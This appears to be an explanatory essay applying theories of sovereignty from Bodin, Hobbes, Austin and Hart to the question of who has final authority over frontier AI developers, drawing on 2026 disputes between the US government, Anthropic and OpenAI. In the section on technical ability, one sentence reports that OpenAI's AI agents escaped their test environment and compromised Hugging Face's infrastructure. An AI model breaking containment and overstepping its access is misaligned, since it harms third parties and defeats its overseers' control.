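# Who has final authority over frontier AI developers, and can democratic institutions hold it?

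## What does it mean to have final authority over an AI developer?

Final authority over an AI developer is the power to direct or halt the company by a decision that no one else can overrule. Who holds it matters most for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried, 2026), a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, argues that the decisions of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind now affect national security and even military planning. All four are American or belong to American parent companies. Chinese companies build powerful models too, but most leading developers are American, so the dispute over who controls them is largely about American law and politics.

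A person or body has final authority over an AI developer's training run if their decision about it stands whatever anybody else decides. Suppose someone orders a developer to stop training a model. The order might come from the chief executive, the board of directors, a government department or a court, and someone else might be able to cancel it. A board can reverse its chief executive, a court can set aside a department's order, and a legislature can change the law on which the court relied. This chain may not end with any one person or body. American courts, for example, can also strike down the legislature's new law, which returns the decision to the courts.

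### What there is to halt

An order could stop training, the long computing run that produces a model. It could also stop employees from using the model internally, which they often do before any customer sees it, or stop the company from releasing it to outsiders. After release, the company can still withdraw the model from some or all users, as long as it runs the model only on its own machines. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, loses this control because anyone can keep a copy, and an order to the company can't recover those copies.

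Authority over one of these activities need not bring authority over the rest. The US Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, was an order about access. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse deployment when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks public release should not be the main checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she says companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so tests required before launch will probably be rushed. Staff can also misuse an unreleased model, and adversaries can steal it. Toner would have assessors examine the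 most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter.

If Toner is right, a power to block releases takes effect rather late, because a developer could keep building and using a model that it had no permission to sell.

### Four meanings of "in charge"

Being in charge of an AI developer can mean any of four things. Legal authority is an entitlement under the law to give binding orders. Effective power is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise have done. Legitimacy is the right to give orders, on grounds that the people subject to them have reason to accept. Technical ability is control of the means to stop a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry makes legitimacy part of authority, following the philosopher R. P. Wolff, who defines authority as a right to command matched by a right to be obeyed. For AI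 developers, it is more useful to separate legal authority from legitimacy, because a statute may give someone a power that many people think nobody should have.

An institution can have legal authority over a developer and almost no other kind. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler who gives away the armed forces keeps the courts "in vain", since nobody is left to carry out their judgments. Similarly, a court today could order a foreign developer to stop training when the company has no staff or property within the court's reach. The court may have jurisdiction under its own law, but the company could ignore the order, the public in the company's home country might see no reason to respect it, and the court would have no technical means of stopping the training itself.

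Effective power without legal authority is harder to spot, because the people who comply seldom announce that they had a choice. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, described a voluntary testing programme for new models, and its section 3(c) disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Yet later that month, Dean Ball told developers in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that in practice they now needed explicit approval from the government. The export directive claimed a legal basis, so the government's request to OpenAI is a clearer example of this kind of power. Days after the directive, according to Fried, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and limit early access to approved partners while federal agencies tested it, and OpenAI agreed. One company's consent to one request is weak evidence of a settled power, and OpenAI may have had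 its own reasons. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products, which gave it good reason to treat the request as an order.

Public opinion is an example of legitimacy without power. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials make the decisions anyway. In a democracy the public has a better claim than most to be heard on the matter, although a poll is not a vote and a majority's preference does not by itself settle what a government may do to a company. These respondents had no way to make their preference binding. Pope Leo XIV addressed the opposite case, power without legitimacy, in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which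 rejected the assumption that technical power automatically confers a right to govern.

A fairly junior employee may have the technical ability to stop a training run. An engineer at the data centre could cut the power to the machines, but would have no legal authority to do so and no claim to decide the matter for everyone else. Colleagues would soon restart the run from its last saved copy. Companies with every right to stop a system have also been unable to do so cleanly. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no technical means of sorting its users by nationality, so it shut out everyone. OpenAI was entitled to stop its own AI agents when, according to LawAI (2026), they escaped their closed test environment in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

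These distinctions help with a question that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked in February 2026, as the Pentagon demanded use of Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions: is a state truly sovereign if a private firm can constrain its use of a decisive military technology? The firm's refusal shows that the state depends on someone else's technical ability and so may have less effective power than its legal powers suggest, although the refusal gives the firm no legal authority over the state.

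### Sovereignty

The classical name for final authority in politics is sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as supreme authority within a territory. The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *The six books of a common-weale*, first published in French in 1576 during a civil war, described the sovereign as someone who commands all others and whom no one can command. If two princes hold equal power, neither can command the other, so neither is sovereign. Hobbes, who blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons divided power between them, argued that power should be undivided because each power of government needs the others. Courts are useless without force, and an army is useless without the power to raise money. He also argued that a king whose power has limits is not sovereign, since whoever can set the limits stands above him. And if the law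 stood above the sovereign, a judge with power to punish would have to apply it. That judge would be the new sovereign and would need a judge in turn, without end. Both writers accepted that an assembly could be sovereign instead of a single person, provided that it was supreme.

Internal sovereignty is authority over everyone within a state's borders, while external sovereignty is freedom from interference by other states and depends on their recognition. A government may have authority over the companies on its soil but none over a developer abroad. Australia's Lowy Institute notes that the leading AI laboratories are subject to the laws of the countries where they operate, but that no overarching authority enforces rules between states. When Washington's order cut off users in other countries, their governments could complain or negotiate but had no higher authority to appeal to. So an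 American company might be able to challenge an official's decision in an American court, while for a hospital in Lyon or Sydney the same decision could be effectively final.

Even within one state, Hobbes's argument from the endless chain of judges suggests that overruling has to end somewhere, but it does not show, as he wanted, that it ends in the same place on every issue. Members of the European Union decide on their own defence but share authority over trade and, in many cases, currency, and this division has not brought the civil war that Hobbes would have predicted. A follower of Hobbes could fairly reply that a member state can leave the Union, and that whoever can take a power back had the sovereignty all along. By the same reasoning, the body that exercises a power over AI developers may not be the one that finally holds it. An agency that licensed new models under a statute would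 look supreme to the companies that applied to it, but the legislature could repeal the statute.

"Sovereign AI", a common label in industrial policy, refers to how far a country relies on foreign technology rather than to who has final authority over an AI developer. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes it as a nation's choice of which AI components to control and which dependencies to accept. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces an older strand of the idea to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted rights over their own data against the federal government. These concerns are serious, but a country could own all its chips, data centres and models and still not have settled who may halt its national developer.

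The word "sovereignty" is also applied to companies. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) uses "frontier-provider sovereignty" for the view that control belongs close to the firms that build the models, since they know most about testing and dangerous capabilities. It contrasts this with control by the organisations that use the models. This dispute is about where in the supply chain decisions should be made, and a developer could win it completely and still be subject to a court.

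### Five questions to ask of any claimant

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every workable arrangement needs identifiable people with defined authority to act. "The government" and "the company" are too vague. Five more exact questions apply to anyone who might have final authority.

- **Who can give the order?** The answer should name an office or a body, and the activity that its order can reach. A power over exports may do nothing about training.
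- **Who can overrule it?** Appeals, new legislation and the dismissal of the official all count. So does speed. An order that a court can lift only after a year is close to final for that year, which is a long time in AI development.
- **Whom do developers in fact obey?** This is a question about conduct, and the text of a statute cannot settle it. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin built his definition of the sovereign on it: the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else.
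- **By what right?** Possible grounds include election, a constitution, ownership and expert knowledge. They can point to different people.
- **To whom do they answer?** Accountability is a relation in which a power-holder must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Publishing a report does not amount to accountability if no reader can do anything about it.

The last of these questions is in some tension with the idea of final authority. Someone who answers to a body that can reverse their decisions does not have final authority. But a body may be able to punish or remove a decision-maker without being able to undo the decision. Voters are in this position when they remove a government after it has acted, and so are shareholders who replace a board after it has released a model.

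After Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, commentators gave very different answers about who has or should have authority. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that authority should lie with government, because a referee cannot also play for one of the teams. Toner wanted neither industry nor government to have full control. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, called for a partnership between companies and regulators. Blockchain Commons concluded that the off-switch exists and that the government controls it, while Lambert (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, predicted that an executive branch with little technical talent would judge releases "on vibes". Some of them were answering different questions, since Blockchain Commons was describing whom Anthropic had obeyed, while Leahy was saying whom it ought to obey. But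 Leahy and Toner do disagree about who should have final authority, and Wendell's partnership would still need a rule for settling disagreements between the partners.

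## How did Austin identify the sovereign, and whom would his test find?

John Austin (1790–1859) thought you could identify a sovereign by looking at whom people obey, regardless of who deserves their obedience. He held the first chair of jurisprudence, the general theory of law, at the new University of London, and turned his lectures there into his only book, *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). His account of sovereignty is part of the book's attempt to separate law in the strict sense from everything else that people call law.

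Austin's method owes much to his older friend Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and legal reformer. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), Bentham distinguished the "Expositor", who explains what the law is, from the "Censor", who argues about what it ought to be. Austin's theory of sovereignty is exposition, so someone could agree with him about who the sovereign is and still think that somebody else ought to have the power.

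### Commands and laws

Austin starts from the idea of a command. A person issues a command when they want someone to do something, make this known, and have both the power and the intention to harm that person for not doing it. Austin calls the threatened harm the sanction, and being liable to it a duty. All three terms describe the same situation, so nobody has a duty, in his sense, unless somebody has issued a command.

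For Austin, a request backed by a threat of punishment is a command, however politely it is worded. By that test, the Pentagon issued a command in February 2026 when it demanded use of Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this "a simple, common-sense request", but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Pentagon threatened two penalties for refusal. It would either use the Defense Production Act, which could let the government effectively commandeer Anthropic's model Claude, or label the company a supply chain risk, which could stop major defence contractors from using its products.

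Anthropic refused, but on Austin's account it still had a duty to comply. For Austin, the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to create a duty, and breaking a duty does not end it. He uses "duty" to mean only that someone is exposed to punishment, so Anthropic could have had a duty to comply without being wrong to refuse.

Someone who offers a reward for a service is trying to persuade, so a government that merely offers an AI developer a contract isn't commanding it to do anything. Persuasion is harder to distinguish from command when the government threatens to take its business away, because losing a reward can hurt as much as a fine. The threat to Anthropic went further, since it also covered the company's sales to other firms.

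Austin defines a law as a command that requires or forbids a whole class of acts. If Parliament forbids the export of corn, it makes a law. If it stops only the corn already loaded and in port, to meet a coming shortage, it issues what Austin calls a particular command, even if the order looks like a statute. A law can bind a single person, so the number of people addressed doesn't determine whether a command is a law. *The Captured Exception* describes the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026 as a single page addressed to the chief executive of one company. The letter is a borderline case because it concerned two particular models, like the corn in port, but also restricted an open-ended class of future acts, giving foreign nationals access to those models.

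Judges and officials make much of the law, but Austin treats all of it as the command of one sovereign by arguing that commands can be tacit. The sovereign could reverse a judge's rule, so when it lets the courts enforce that rule, it shows that it wants people to follow it.

### The two conditions for being sovereign

For Austin, most of a society must habitually obey its sovereign, and the sovereign must not habitually obey any human superior. He specified "human" because he thought everyone, including sovereigns, was subject to God.

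A habit of obedience takes more than a few acts of compliance. When the allied armies occupied France in 1815, the French government obeyed the allied rulers, and the French people obeyed them through their government. Austin still regarded the French government as sovereign, because the orders were few and the obedience was brief. He took the same view of Saxony, a weak state that gave way to the great powers of the Holy Alliance whenever they pressed it. Similarly, a country whose hospitals lose an American AI model because of an order from Washington may be badly dependent on the United States, but its government remains sovereign in Austin's sense unless it regularly obeys American orders. Austin never said how many acts make a habit, and he admitted that his definition was a fallible test in particular cases.

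Austin also distinguishes obeying a command from deferring to an opinion. His example is the Ottoman sultan and the Janissaries, the infantry corps whose support the sultan relied on. If the corps, acting as an organised body, had regularly given the sultan orders and he had regularly obeyed, it would have been sovereign, alone or jointly with him. He was still sovereign if he merely took care not to upset the corps. By the same reasoning, a president who shapes AI policy to please the heads of AI companies is only deferring to them. They would share in sovereignty if they acted together to issue orders, backed these with threats, and usually got their way. Much corporate influence would fail this test, even where the public could see little difference in the results.

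The sovereign must also be determinate, meaning that it must be possible in principle to say exactly who belongs to it. Its members can be identified by name, like the partners in a firm, or by description, like the members of the British Parliament, who are whoever is king, the peers entitled to vote and the elected members of the Commons. But "most gentlemen" is indeterminate, because nobody can list them, so they cannot meet, decide or give an order as a body. Austin mentions a shared opinion among barristers against currying favour with attorneys. Nobody could say exactly which barristers held it, so they couldn't command anything. If some of them had met and passed a resolution, those who met would have been a determinate body. Americans who tell pollsters that they want AI development paused are indeterminate in the same way, so they cannot command a pause.

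Austin compared his definition with that of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had defined sovereign power as power whose acts no other human will can annul. Grotius's definition is close to the idea of final authority over an AI developer. Austin objected that it left out the obedience of the subjects, and that no government on earth would meet it, because even the most powerful one sometimes gives way to others. So a body can have final authority over a particular decision without being sovereign in Austin's sense. A court might have the last word on whether a developer must withdraw a model, yet not be the body that most Americans ultimately obey.

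### Why no law can bind the sovereign

Hobbes had argued that a judge with power over the sovereign would simply be a new sovereign. Austin reached the same conclusion from his definitions of law and duty:

1. A legal duty exists only where a sovereign has commanded something of a subject and threatened harm for disobedience.
2. Suppose that a sovereign has a legal duty. Then some other person or body must have issued the command and must be able to impose the harm.
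3. The supposed sovereign is therefore subject to someone else, and so is not sovereign after all.
4. If a law binds this higher body too, there must be another body above it. The series can't go on for ever, so it must end with someone whom no law binds.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, that a legal limit needs a commander. If a constitution can limit what a legislature is able to enact without commanding it to do anything, that step fails and the series never starts. H. L. A. Hart, the twentieth-century English legal philosopher, made this one of his main objections.

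Austin thought that a sovereign could not bind itself, because a rule someone makes for himself is only a principle, which he can drop when he likes. The Roman people once resolved never to pass penal measures against particular individuals, and wrote the resolution into the Twelve Tables, their earliest code of law. Austin thought that if they later passed such a measure, it was still legal. The Acts that united England and Scotland declared that the established churches of both countries must continue. In Austin's view, Parliament could abolish either church without breaking the law, though it would outrage many people and might commit a sin.

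Such promises bind a sovereign through positive morality, Austin's name for rules that people enforce through opinion and social pressure. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed in September 2026 and that President Trump called "morally binding", though it applies to companies rather than to a sovereign. When a sovereign breaks a constitutional rule, Austin says, it acts unconstitutionally but not illegally. Subjects who resist the act are breaking the law, even when the constitution is on their side.

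This puts the sovereign outside the law only in the sense that it has no legal duties and no court can lawfully punish it. Austin still thought that God's law applied to governments as much as to anyone, and that people could largely discover that law by asking what serves the general happiness. He also thought that fear of public anger restrained governments in practice. But he saw no legal difference between free governments and tyrannies on this point, and wrote that "every supreme government is legally despotic".

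The argument covers only the sovereign as a whole. Where several people or bodies make up the sovereign, the law can bind each of them separately. An Act of Parliament could make the king punishable for issuing proclamations as if they were statutes, and members of Parliament have to obey the laws they vote for. American courts' power to rule against a president is therefore consistent with Austin's argument, and is evidence that the president is not the sovereign.

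### Whom Austin named

Austin thought that, strictly speaking, the British sovereign was the king, the peers and the voters who elected the House of Commons, though he often called Parliament sovereign, as most writers of his time did. He regarded the members of the Commons as only trustees for those voters. He found it absurd to suppose that voters authorise their representatives to give away the voters' share of power, for example to the king.

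The trust had no legal force, however. If members of the Commons had joined with the king and the Lords to extend their own term from seven years to twenty, no court could have punished them, and the voters could only have shown their anger. Austin explained that to make the trust legally binding, the voters would have to take part directly in making the law that bound their representatives, which would create a second legislature above the ordinary one. Courts would then refuse to apply any statute that conflicted with this higher law. He knew such an arrangement was possible because New York had one. Its citizens had established the state's constitution directly, and its courts treated conflicting statutes as invalid.

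Austin thought that neither the president nor Congress was sovereign in the United States as a whole. Together they were "merely a subject minister" of a larger body, the governments of all the states acting jointly. By a state's government he meant the citizens who elect its legislature. His evidence was Article V of the Constitution, under which three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, through their legislatures or special conventions. Whoever can change the Constitution can change the powers of every institution under it. The body he named has no officers and has never met in one place, and Austin conceded that the sovereign in a federation is "not conspicuous and easily perceived".

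Bentham was more willing than Austin to accept limits on supreme power. He acknowledged in the *Fragment* that an express agreement, such as the terms on which states join a federation, could limit a supreme government. In a manuscript from the early 1780s, he imagined a state in which one man has every power, except that a second man can try him on a public accusation and carry out the sentence. Bentham said the two men hold sovereignty jointly. Austin could have agreed, since he also thought several bodies could make up one sovereign.

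Bentham and Austin differ more over what obedience shows. Bentham defined the sovereign by the people's disposition to obey, and people might be disposed to obey a government about some kinds of act and not others. He still denied that a sovereign's command could be illegal, but on his account the sovereign's power could end where that disposition ended. We can therefore ask separately who has final authority over exporting a model, training one or publishing its weights, whereas under Austin's theory the answer is the same for all three.

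### Applying the test to an American developer

Austin designed his conditions for whole societies, not companies, so on his theory the final authority over an American AI developer would be the sovereign of the United States. One way to look for that sovereign is to start with the people closest to a training run, ask whom they habitually obey, and then ask the same question about each person or body they obey.

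Austin's test would find no sovereign inside the company, however much power its people have over the machines, because they all habitually obey someone else. Engineers follow their managers' instructions, managers follow the chief executive's, and the chief executive normally answers to a board of directors. The directors are used to obeying too, since the company pays its taxes, complies with court judgments and follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated.

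Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 did not end its habit of obedience, since such a habit is not ended by one refusal or created by one submission. After the refusal, Fried recounts, President Trump told all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology, giving most of them six months to make the change. In June, Anthropic switched off its two newest models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Austin's example of a subject who had broken free is Frederick the Great of Prussia. As a prince of the German empire, Frederick was formally under the emperor's authority, but he was "in a habit of thrashing its armies". No AI developer is in that position, and even one that obeyed nobody would not be sovereign unless most of some society also obeyed it.

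Austin held that a viceroy isn't sovereign if he habitually obeys the ruler who appointed him, even if a whole province obeys him. The Secretary of Commerce is in much the same position, because the president can dismiss the Secretary and Congress can rewrite the statutes that the department enforces.

Whether the president is sovereign under Austin's test depends on facts that could change. Presidents have generally complied with court judgments and with statutes they dislike, and if this habit persists, the president is not sovereign. But Austin insisted that sovereignty is a question of fact. If a president routinely ignored the courts and Congress, and soldiers, officials and most citizens still obeyed him, Austin would have to say that he had become sovereign, whatever the Constitution said. A single act of defiance would not be enough, but Austin gives no way of telling when defiance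 has become routine. So during a struggle between a president and the courts over an AI company, Austin's test might not show who was sovereign until the struggle was over.

Congress can override a president's veto and pass laws that bind every developer in the country, but it regularly accepts it when courts refuse to enforce its statutes. The Supreme Court is not clearly sovereign either, because judges claim only to apply the Constitution, and those who amend the Constitution can overturn their rulings. In 1895 the Court struck down a federal income tax, and in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment allowed one. An amendment could also overturn a ruling that protected an AI developer from regulation.

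It is fairly clear that nobody from the engineer to the Supreme Court is sovereign, as long as present habits hold. That leaves the citizens of the states as amenders of the Constitution. They have no human superior, so they meet the second condition, but it is much less clear that most Americans habitually obey them. They have amended the Constitution only 27 times, most recently in 1992, and have never given an order to an AI developer.

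Austin would reply that those who can amend the Constitution command tacitly, by leaving statutes and rulings in place. But leaving a ruling in place is evidence that they want it only if they could easily have changed it. An amendment now needs ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so 13 can block one. Suppose the Supreme Court struck down an AI safety law, most Americans wanted to reverse the ruling, and an amendment failed because 13 small states rejected it. The ruling would stand, but it would be strange to call it the command of the citizens as a body.

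Considering the same citizens as ordinary voters does not help much. They choose the president and Congress, whom Austin would call their trustees. But voters cannot order a developer to stop a training run, and if their trustees ignore their wishes, they usually have to wait for the next election. Universal suffrage adds a difficulty that was less pressing in 1832, when the electorate was a small part of the population. Austin's theory separates the sovereign few from the many who obey. He allowed that a member of a sovereign body could also be its subject, but he set aside the case of a whole community governing itself as too improbable to discuss. When nearly every adult can vote, most of the people who are supposed to obey the sovereign also belong to it, and it is hard to say what their habit of obedience consists of, an objection Hart later pressed as well.

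Even if the amenders are the sovereign, they could not do much about a particular training run. The states ratified the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, faster than any other, and that took about a hundred days after Congress proposed it in 1971. A developer could finish training a model and release it in that time.

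## What did Hart object to, and what survives of Austin's account?

H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992), professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, thought Austin's theory was fundamentally wrong. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he first rebuilt it in the strongest form he could, working out defences that Austin had only hinted at, and then argued that it had to fail. Austin explained law using only orders, threats, habits and obedience. Hart's central claim is that no combination of these amounts to a rule, and that without rules we can't explain how anyone gets the right to give or overrule an order.

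### Being obliged and having an obligation

Hart begins, in *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, with a gunman who threatens to shoot a bank clerk unless the clerk hands over the money. Austin would call this a command. Hart thinks that word suggests authority, which the gunman lacks, so he calls it an order backed by threats and asks what would turn it into law. The orders would have to cover kinds of conduct and classes of people. They would have to stay in force, with people still expecting punishment for disobedience long after first hearing of them. Most people would have to obey most of the time, and whoever gave the orders would have to be supreme at home and independent of anyone abroad. With these additions, the gunman's order looks much like a criminal statute.

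Hart writes in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that we would say the clerk was obliged to hand over the money, but not that he had an obligation to do so. "He was obliged" mostly describes the clerk's beliefs and motives, namely that he expected harm and acted to avoid it. "He had an obligation" means that a rule applied to him, whether or not he had anything to fear. A man who has fled the country or successfully bribed the police can still have an obligation to report for military service. Austin can't say so, because for him a duty is just exposure to punishment, which this man has escaped. Hart's deeper objection is that Austin treats a broken rule only as grounds for predicting punishment, when it also gives people a reason to punish.

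This distinction changes how we should describe two events of 2026. On Austin's account, the threats behind the Pentagon's demand were enough to put Anthropic under a duty to comply. On Hart's, Anthropic could have had an obligation only if a valid rule required it to comply. Anthropic was not obliged to comply either, because we normally say that only of people who gave in. OpenAI did give in when the administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. If it agreed because it feared losing its products as Anthropic had, it was obliged to agree, but a mere request gave it no obligation. Someone who watched only OpenAI's conduct could not tell whether it had an obligation or was merely obliged.

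### Laws that are not orders

Many laws don't require anyone to do anything. Under the English Wills Act of 1837, one of Hart's examples in *The Variety of Laws*, a will needs two witnesses. If only one signs, the will has no legal effect, but the person making it has not committed an offence or broken any duty. Hart calls rules like this power-conferring, because they let people do things if they choose to, such as make a will, enter a contract or marry. Similar rules give judges the power to try cases and legislatures the power to pass statutes.

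These rules matter to AI developers because they give officials the power to halt a company and courts the power to overrule the officials. Hart's example is the English county court, which in his day could try disputes over land only if the land's rateable value was no more than £100 a year. A judge who ruled on more valuable land committed no offence, and the order remained in force until a higher court set it aside, because there would be chaos if everyone could decide for themselves which court orders counted. Hart says the higher court reverses an order if the judge got the law or the facts wrong, but quashes it if the judge had no power to make it, even if the order was sensible. In the same way, a court could agree with a government department that an AI model was dangerous and still find that the department had no power to withdraw it.

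Defenders of Austin have tried to treat power-conferring rules as orders. One suggestion, which Austin adopted without developing it, is that the invalidity of an improperly witnessed will is a kind of punishment. Hart replies that punishments exist to discourage something, and nobody is trying to discourage people from making informal promises, or legislators from proposing bills that fail to win a majority. He adds that a law against assault would still be an intelligible rule without its penalty, but there would be no rule requiring two witnesses if a will with one were also valid, just as football would have no scoring rule if a shot that missed the goal still counted.

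Another suggestion, which the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen took furthest, is that a power-conferring rule is only a fragment of a longer order. The rule about witnesses becomes part of an instruction to the courts: if a will has two witnesses, and other conditions hold, then penalise an executor who refuses to carry it out. Hart admits that we could rewrite all law this way, but replies that we could also rewrite the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire and the scorer, and we would lose sight of how the players use them. His reply shows that the rewriting is unhelpful more than false, and the idea still has supporters. Morrison (2016) argues in *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* that even contract laws are ultimately commands that the sovereign backs with force. Kramer sides with Hart against Austin here in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, but complains that Hart neglected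 power-conferring laws at some key points in his own theory.

Even criminal statutes, which fit Austin's account best, differ from the gunman's order because they usually apply to the people who made them. If Congress banned the use of a certain AI model, the ban would normally cover members of Congress too. Austin's defenders can reply that legislators give orders in their official capacity and receive them as private citizens. Hart accepts this but adds that we need rules to know when someone is acting officially. He thinks a promise is a better model of legislation than a threat, because someone who makes a promise uses a procedure that other people recognise, and can bind himself by it.

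Custom causes a different problem, because nobody ordered it. Austin's answer was that the sovereign tacitly commands whatever it lets the courts enforce. Hart imagines a sergeant who makes his men do extra chores, and a general who hears about it and does nothing. The general may want the chores done, or he may only want to keep a useful sergeant happy and hope that the men find a way out of them. The general at least knew about the chores and had time to think about them, whereas legislatures rarely consider the customs that courts apply, and voters hardly ever do. Hart also rejects the idea that American citizens tacitly command every ruling that they fail to reverse by amending the Constitution, because their failure to amend it is often a reliable sign of "ignorance and indifference".

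### The king's son and the witchcraft statute

Hart's most important arguments are about the sovereign. In *Sovereign and Subject* he imagines an absolute monarch, Rex, whose subjects have each obeyed him for many years. None of them needs an opinion about whether Rex ought to be in charge. When Rex dies and his son, Rex II, issues his first order, Hart asks whether that order is law.

The people had a habit of obeying Rex II's father, but that habit can't give Rex II a right to anything, or even make it likely that they will obey him. On Austin's theory, he is not sovereign until they have obeyed him for some time, and until then nobody in the country can make law. Gaps like this do occur in troubled times, but most legal systems avoid them with a rule of succession. If people already accept a rule that the eldest son inherits the throne, Rex II can make law in his first hour. His order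 could still be law even if he died that evening, before anyone had a chance to obey him. American officials rely on rules of the same kind. A Secretary of Commerce who took office in the morning could sign a valid order to an AI developer in the afternoon, and the company's lawyers would not wait to see whether people developed a habit of obeying her.

Austin allowed that a sovereign can be identified by a description, such as "whoever is king", so he might have replied that the people had a habit of obeying whoever fitted it. Hart answers that this would still be only something they regularly did. For Rex II to have a right to succeed, they must also treat the description as settling whom they ought to obey, which makes it a rule.

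A habit and a rule can produce the same behaviour. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, they have a habit, and nobody blames those who stay at home. Where there is a rule, people criticise those who break it and generally think the criticism justified, and at least some of them regard the rule as a standard for everybody. Chess players all move the queen in the same ways, but they would also object if an opponent moved it like a knight, and the opponent would normally accept the objection. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. It need not involve any feeling of pressure, since a hardened swindler may feel nothing about the rent he owes.

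Hart contrasts the internal point of view with that of an observer who records only behaviour. After watching a busy street for a while, the observer can predict that most cars will stop when the light turns red. But he will treat the light as a sign that cars are about to stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, and miss that the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. Austin describes obedience from this observer's position when he calls it a habit.

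Habit also fails to explain why laws outlive the people who made them. In 1944 an English court convicted a medium, Helen Duncan, under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, though the English of 1944 could hardly have had a habit of obeying George II and his Parliament. The United States relies on old statutes too. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1950, against Anthropic.

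Hobbes argued, and Bentham and Austin agreed, that an old law is still law because the present sovereign could stop the courts enforcing it and chooses not to. Hart points out that English judges in his time would apply a Victorian statute that nobody had repealed but not one that Parliament had repealed under Edward VII. They could distinguish the two without asking what the present Parliament wanted, because they followed a rule about which acts of past and present Parliaments count as law. Hobbes's explanation also gets the order wrong, since an old statute is already law before courts enforce it, and that is why they enforce it.

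### Limits that nobody commands

Hart rejects Austin's assumption that every legal limit is a duty, which underlies Austin's claim that no law can bind the sovereign. Suppose Rex's people accept a rule that whatever he orders is law, except orders to imprison people without trial. If Rex issues such an order anyway, he breaks no law and disobeys no one, but the order is invalid and the courts will ignore it. Hart calls this kind of limit a disability, meaning that Rex lacks the legal power to make such an order law. It differs from a ban on cycling on the pavement, which imposes a duty that a cyclist can break.

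The First Amendment to the US Constitution sets a limit of this sort by denying Congress the power to make laws abridging the freedom of speech. If Congress made it a crime for AI companies to publish criticism of the government, the courts would refuse to apply the statute, but the members who voted for it would have committed no offence. Nobody has to command Congress to respect the limit, so Austin's series of ever higher bodies is unnecessary.

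Hart can therefore separate two things that Austin treated as one, being supreme and being unlimited. Rex is the supreme lawmaker if his laws override everyone else's, even if he can't make some laws. Whether he habitually obeys anybody is irrelevant, or at most evidence about whether he is supreme. Even if he did whatever Tyrannus, the king of the neighbouring country, told him to, his laws would still be the law of his own country, as long as its rules gave Tyrannus no authority there. A body with final authority over an AI developer could be limited in the same way. For example, an agency might have the final say on whether a company may release a model but no power over how the company trains it.

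A defender of Austin could reply that a rule voiding Rex's decree does nothing for the prisoners if judges and jailers carry out the decree anyway. Hart would agree, because he thinks such limits exist only where officials take them seriously. But officials can refuse to enforce the decree without giving Rex orders, and without Rex being in the habit of obeying them.

### Why the voters cannot be the sovereign

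Where a legislature has legal limits, Austin looked for the sovereign among the voters who elect it. Hart objects that, with universal suffrage, most people would habitually be obeying themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* still lists the lack of an identifiable sovereign in democracies among the problems with Austin's theory.

Austin could reply that the same people act in two capacities, giving orders as voters and obeying them as private individuals. Hart agrees that we can draw this distinction, but asks how we know when people are acting as an electorate. The Americans who told pollsters they favoured a pause in AI development might well have given the same answer on a ballot. It would have had a different effect there only because there are rules about who may vote, when, on what and how to count the result. Without those rules we could not identify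 anything that the electorate had done.

This defeats the theory, because the electorate cannot have made the rules by ordering them. Nothing counts as an order from the electorate until the rules exist and people have followed them. Austin can't avoid the problem by treating the rules as a mere description of the people's habit of obedience, because we can't identify the electorate without using the rules. A king's subjects might habitually obey only the orders he puts in writing and signs, but we can identify the king whether or not he has signed anything.

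Article V of the US Constitution raises a further difficulty for Austin because it limits the people he took to be sovereign. They may not deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids amending two articles, including the one that protects human dignity. If a sovereign has no legal limits, then the people who can amend these constitutions are not sovereign either. One could retreat again and say that society as a whole has tacitly ordered the limits by not revolting against them. But that would make revolution a way of passing laws, which Hart thinks is reason enough to give up the theory.

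### The rule of recognition

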